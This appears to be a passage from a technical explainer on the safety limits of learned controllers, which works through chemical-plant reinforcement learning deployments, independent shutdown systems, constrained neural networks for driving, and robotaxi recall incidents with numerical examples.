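Suppose a controller had set the feed to this tower using the tank's factor, 1 − L/3. At a reading of 2.64 metres the factor is 0.12, so the feed would have continued even with the true level at ten times the limit. As the reading fell, the factor would have grown and let the network add more feed. If the instrument reads no higher than 2.74 metres, the factor can't fall below about 0.09, even when the instrument is correctly calibrated. The designer would have to make the factor reach zero at a level the instrument can read, but that would not have helped at Texas City, where the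 reading was falling.

The error exceeded 27 metres, far more than any practical margin could cover. A controller could compare the reading with the volume of liquid that has flowed in and out, and stop the feed when the two disagree. That check is separate from the factor and needs working flow meters.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found in its preliminary investigation that the tower should not have been started up, because its level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning. The tower also had a history of abnormal start-ups with high liquid levels. A network trained on records of normal running would have had few examples of such states. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* places responsibility for the accident throughout the company, not only on the faulty instruments.

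### Learned controllers in working plants

The best-documented industrial case is a distillation column at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which ENEOS Materials now owns. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. A reinforcement learning controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, did this for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after about a year of trials, and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The controller kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C.

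Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, describes how the plant enforces its limits. Engineers first trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and entered the ones they accepted by hand. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the model "was never the only safety barrier". The controller now sets the valves directly, but rule-based limits restrict it, operators can switch it off, and the existing alarms and interlocks remain active. Interlocks are automatic rules that block an action or shut equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit.

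Neither account mentions a multiplying factor that falls to zero, so the plant's record is evidence for this arrangement of safeguards, not for the multiplicative structure. If the rules cap the valve positions, they limit the controller's commands but not the liquid level.

Sakura reported more than four years of operation without problems related to the model. By the statistical rule applied to the 10,000 simulated days, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about three problems every four years. This evidence is good enough for saving steam, but it cannot show that a dangerous failure is rare enough.

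Later deployments follow the same pattern. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learned controllers run the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses steam and a solvent called amine. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. The engineers again began with a simulator and introduced the controllers in steps, and they left the plant's safety and interlock functions intact.

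In November 2026, Yokogawa made learned control a standard function of CENTUM, its main plant control system (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, the function runs in the same controller as the ordinary control loops. If so, one hardware fault could disable the learned controller, the ordinary loops and any limits programmed beside them.

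### Why the shutdown system stays separate

An independent shutdown system has its own sensor, logic and valve. The tank could have a float switch at 2.7 metres that closes a valve on the main supply to both pipes. This would also stop the flow that the learned valve does not control, and it would work even if the level transmitter were wrong.

Suppose the control system lets the level rise too far once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the two fail independently, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that both use the same level transmitter, and that this transmitter causes a tenth of the control failures. Those failures also disable the shutdown system, so the tank overflows about once in 90 years. Improving the network or the factor cannot prevent the overflows caused by the transmitter.

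The vanishing factor can still prevent some shutdowns. If it reaches zero at 2.5 metres, below the float switch, the network cannot trigger a shutdown when there is no unmodelled inflow. Fewer shutdowns also mean fewer restarts, and the Texas City explosion happened during a restart.

The shutdown action must also suit the process. Closing the supply is enough for the tank, but the reactor with 50 kilograms of unreacted feed would still heat up by 25 degrees without cooling. Its shutdown system also needs a way to remove heat or stop the reaction, such as an emergency coolant supply independent of the normal one.

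## What goes wrong in automated driving outside the modelled conditions?

A car does all its braking and steering through its tyres, so a loss of grip affects the normal controller and every backup at once. A chemical plant, by contrast, can have a second valve or coolant supply for emergencies.

### A speed limit on ice

Suppose a car's controller commands a speed of v = 0.5d, where v is in metres per second and d is the distance in metres to a stationary obstacle. This is the product form with the raw output fixed at 0.5. At 30 metres, the commanded speed is 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Because the commanded speed falls at half the rate the gap closes, the car must brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to match it. A car with good tyres can brake this hard on dry asphalt. The required braking eases as the car slows, and in theory the car never reaches the obstacle.

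On ice that limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 15²/2 = 112.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. If it starts braking as hard as it can 30 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at √(15² − 2 × 30), or about 12.8 metres per second. The controller obeys its rule throughout. With 10 metres to go, it commands 5 metres per second, but the car is moving at 13.6. The proof depends on the car following the command, which it can't do on ice.

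The table repeats the calculation for other surfaces, using round values for the braking that each one allows.

| Surface | Braking available | Stopping distance from 15 m/s | Speed at an obstacle 30 m away | Highest speed that allows a stop in 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 8 m/s² | 14 m | Stops in time | 21.9 m/s |
| Wet asphalt | 5 m/s² | 22.5 m | Stops in time | 17.3 m/s |
| Packed snow | 2 m/s² | 56 m | 10.2 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
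| Ice | 1 m/s² | 112.5 m | 12.8 m/s | 7.7 m/s |

On wet asphalt the car breaks the speed rule but doesn't hit anything. It can't slow down fast enough at first, and it exceeds the commanded speed until it is 10 metres from the obstacle.

A safe set that includes speed, like the one for the sliding mass, doesn't solve the problem, because its formula needs a value for the braking deceleration. If that value is 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres from an obstacle, counts as safe with 7.5 metres to spare, even on ice. The designer could assume ice everywhere, but a speed proportional to the gap would then have to be v = d/15, and the car would start slowing from 15 metres per second when it was 225 metres from the obstacle, even on a dry road.

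### ConstraintNet

Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, include the car's braking in the limit on the network's output. Their network, ConstraintNet, controls the acceleration of a car that is following another. At each reading, a separate calculation supplies the lowest and highest permitted accelerations, a_min and a_max. The network's last layer then outputs

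u = a_min + (a_max − a_min)w,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the raw outputs. The command therefore stays within the interval for any weights.

This is a variant of the product form in which the factor is the width of the permitted interval, which comes from a model of how the two cars will move. The calculation of a_max extrapolates the motion of the car ahead, allows for a response time, and requires that braking within set limits on deceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) will preserve a minimum distance. The lower limit, a_min, stops the car from reversing and keeps its braking within the range that an international standard sets for adaptive cruise control.

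Brosowsky and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator where traffic included stop-and-go driving and cars cutting in. They compared it with an unconstrained network and with one whose command they clipped to the same interval. After a million training steps, they tested each controller on 100 episodes of up to five minutes. Lower is better in every column.

| Controller | Crash rate | Error in following distance | Discomfort |
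|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 0.7% | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| Unconstrained network, clipped | 0.0% | 4.8 | 1.52 |
| ConstraintNet | 0.0% | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Clipping also prevented crashes, so the safety came from the interval. Building the interval into the network mainly improved the driving. The crash figures are weak evidence on their own, because no crashes in 100 episodes is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%.

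Brosowsky and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the interval, rare crashes might still occur when another car cuts in closely. Suppose the controlled car is travelling at 30 metres per second when another pulls in 10 metres ahead at 20. To avoid contact, the controlled car must brake at 5 metres per second squared or more. If the controller is limited to 3.5, every permitted command leads to a collision at a closing speed of at least 5.5 metres per second.

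Ice has the same effect here as in the simple speed rule. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 10 metres per second and the calculation assumes braking of 3.5 metres per second squared. The calculated stopping distance is about 14 metres, so when the car is 30 metres from the queue, the interval can still include positive accelerations, even though the car already needs 50 metres to stop on ice.

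### A lane-keeping network checked on a grid

In *Constrained Training for Guided Feedback Controller*, Gottschalk and Gerdts (2022) train a network to drive a simulated car along a curved road and around a parked car. They use a penalty during training instead of building the road's edge into the network's output, then check the network at a very large number of positions on the road.

Each position on the road has a guiding direction. In the middle, it runs parallel to the road, and it turns inwards in proportion to the distance from the middle, reaching 30 degrees at the edge. The car's actual direction of travel must be within 30 degrees of this guide. At the edge, the most outward direction allowed is therefore parallel to the road, which is Nagumo's condition for staying on it.

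Gottschalk and Gerdts require the cosine of the angle between the car's direction and the guide to be at least cos 30°, or about 0.866. A computer can check this only at separate grid points, so they also need to know how much the cosine can change between those points. To find out, they use the network's weights to bound how steeply its output changes with its input, and they monitor that bound during training. They also assume that the car never moves slower than 0.5 units per second, because the direction of a very slow motion can change abruptly.

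Under these assumptions, the cosine changes by at most 347 per unit of distance across the road and at most 1,047 per unit along it. Gottschalk and Gerdts tighten the permitted angle to 22.5 degrees at the grid points, leaving a margin of just over 0.05 in the cosine. The grid points can therefore be at most 0.05/347, or about 0.00014 units, apart across the road and 0.05/1,047, or about 0.00005 units, apart along it. A stretch of road one unit wide and about two units long needs about 300 million points.

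The network trained with the penalty passed the check everywhere. A network trained without it failed at some positions, but the plotted run did not reveal this because that network also avoided the parked car and stayed on the road. The check covers one finished network, so the designer has to repeat it after any further training.

The guarantee also depends on a very simple car model, in which the controller sets the speed and direction of travel immediately. Gottschalk and Gerdts acknowledge that their method needs this direct influence and that the inequality is otherwise too restrictive. They leave more realistic models to later work.

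A real car needs time and grip to change direction. Suppose it reaches the edge of its lane at 15 metres per second, heading outwards by 5 degrees. If the tyres can provide 7.5 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, the car drifts another 11 centimetres before it is parallel to the lane. On the ice it drifts 86 centimetres. As with the sliding mass, a usable safe set would have to include more than position, in this case the car's heading and the available grip.

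### Perception errors and control errors

Both methods assume that the car's picture of the road is correct. On real roads, a car can fail because that picture is wrong (a perception error) or because the software responds badly to a correct picture (a control error). A vanishing factor can only help with control errors, because the software computes the factor from whatever picture it has. The events below test assumptions that the product form shares with other controllers, not the product form itself.

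On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi's software had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the woman then fell out of view of the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and that the taxi ran over her before it stopped. The software classified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 6 metres.

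A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. Fox Business reports that the software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track her, and that Exponent found no fault in the sensors. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) places the defect in Cruise's collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was.

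This was a perception error. The car pulled over as commanded, but the command was based on a wrong classification. A factor that scaled the car's speed by the distance to the nearest tracked person would have permitted the same movement, because the car was not tracking anyone underneath it.

Nearly the opposite failure occurred in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, when an empty taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at a lower speed. Floodwater swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, as WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) recounts. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

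Here the software had detected the danger, so the main error was in how it responded. But manufacturers supply the information in these recall reports, and Waymo left the cause field blank. The car may, for instance, have underestimated the depth, which would make this partly a perception error.

A vanishing factor could prevent this kind of failure if the designer treated the edge of the water as a boundary, because the commanded speed would fall to zero there. The car would also need enough grip to follow that command on a wet road. If the designer treated all standing water as a boundary, the car would stop at puddles, so the factor still depends on the system being able to distinguish puddles from floods.

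### Closed lanes, school buses and police officers

Another Waymo recall in 2026 involved both kinds of error. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

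The product form handles priority between constraints poorly. If the designer multiplies one factor for the closed lane by another for the hazard beside it, the car slows as it nears either and may stop in a live freeway lane, where other drivers could run into it. The structure treats zero speed as safe, although stopping on a freeway is often unsafe.

Waymo's new software addressed both errors. It recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. All the affected cars had the software by 29 June. However, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

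School buses caused a similar difficulty. In the US, drivers must generally wait while a stopped bus has its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the arm had retracted, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Because the car slowed, its software had probably detected the bus but made an error in deciding when to go. The recall covered only software released between 20 August and 5 November 2025, so a system that handled a situation acceptably in July can fail in September after an update. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that in November 2026 the regulator was investigating whether the remedy had worked.

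Some errors arise in prediction, between perception and control. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists an earlier Waymo recall over software that might wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. A towed vehicle follows the tow truck regardless of which way its own wheels point. The software can detect such a vehicle accurately and still misplace the boundary a second later. ConstraintNet would also be vulnerable to this error because it extrapolates the motion of the car ahead.

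These recalls don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes Waymo's own figures, which put its cars at 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, over 170 million driverless miles. But this average mostly reflects ordinary driving. Floods and closed freeway lanes make up so few of those miles that a car could handle them badly without changing the average much.

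### Limiting where the car drives

The usual reply to such failures is that no controller has to work everywhere. The designer specifies the conditions in which the system may drive, such as road types, speeds and weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. Any guarantee then depends on stated conditions. For example, if the road allows braking of at least 5 metres per second squared and the car starts in the corresponding safe set, it stays in that set.

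Waymo first responded to the flood by narrowing the domain in which its cars could drive. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the recall report. Narrowing the domain is quick because it doesn't require anyone to find out why the software drove into the water, but it also removes the service from those roads, sometimes when they are dry.

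A domain only protects the car if something detects when the car is about to leave it. Suppose the domain excludes ice, and a monitor detects ice by watching for wheels that slip under braking. A car travelling at 15 metres per second on ice has to start braking 112.5 metres before an obstacle to avoid hitting it. If it first brakes hard at 30 metres, the monitor detects the ice correctly, but too late to prevent a crash.

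The monitor therefore has to use signs that appear earlier, such as air temperature or reports from other cars, and these are less reliable. Suppose 1 drive in 100 meets ice, and the monitor detects 95% of icy drives but raises an alarm on 5% of the others. In 10,000 drives, it misses 5 icy ones and raises 590 alarms. Of these, 495 are false, so the operator will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

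A monitor may also share the fault it is supposed to detect. The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, so a monitor that relied on the same recognition software would not have detected the closure either. The shared level transmitter in the tank example caused the same problem. A list of planned closures from the road authority would be an independent source, and Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones better. However, such a list would not include unplanned closures.

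### Fallback manoeuvres

When a monitor raises an alarm, the car has to switch to a fallback action, such as stopping in its lane, pulling over or asking a remote operator for help. This action corresponds to the fallback command a(x) in the product form, and it needs a valid model as much as normal driving does.

Cruise's pullover was a fallback manoeuvre, meant to get the car out of traffic after a collision. It was safe only if the software had classified the collision correctly and nobody was under the car. It also depended on locating the kerb, and according to Exponent, the taxi had a location error too and failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

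Staying put would have been right in San Francisco, but no single manoeuvre is right everywhere. A car that stops may be hit from behind in a fast freeway lane or float away in rising water. The designer needs several fallbacks and a way to choose between them, and that choice depends on the same perception system that may have just failed. A remote operator can help if there is time, but a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in two seconds.

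The backup method described earlier, which simulates the fallback before relying on it, has the same dependence. If the simulation assumes braking of 7.5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in 15 metres, so a state with 30 metres of clear road passes the test. On ice, the real car needs nearly four times that.

A fallback can be designed to rely less on the model. Braking at 1 metre per second squared is possible on dry asphalt, on snow and on the ice in this example, so the car can plan a stop at that rate without knowing which surface it is on. It must then drive slowly enough to stop at that rate within the road it can see is clear. With 30 metres of clear road, that limits it to 7.7 metres per second, about half the speed that the original rule allowed.
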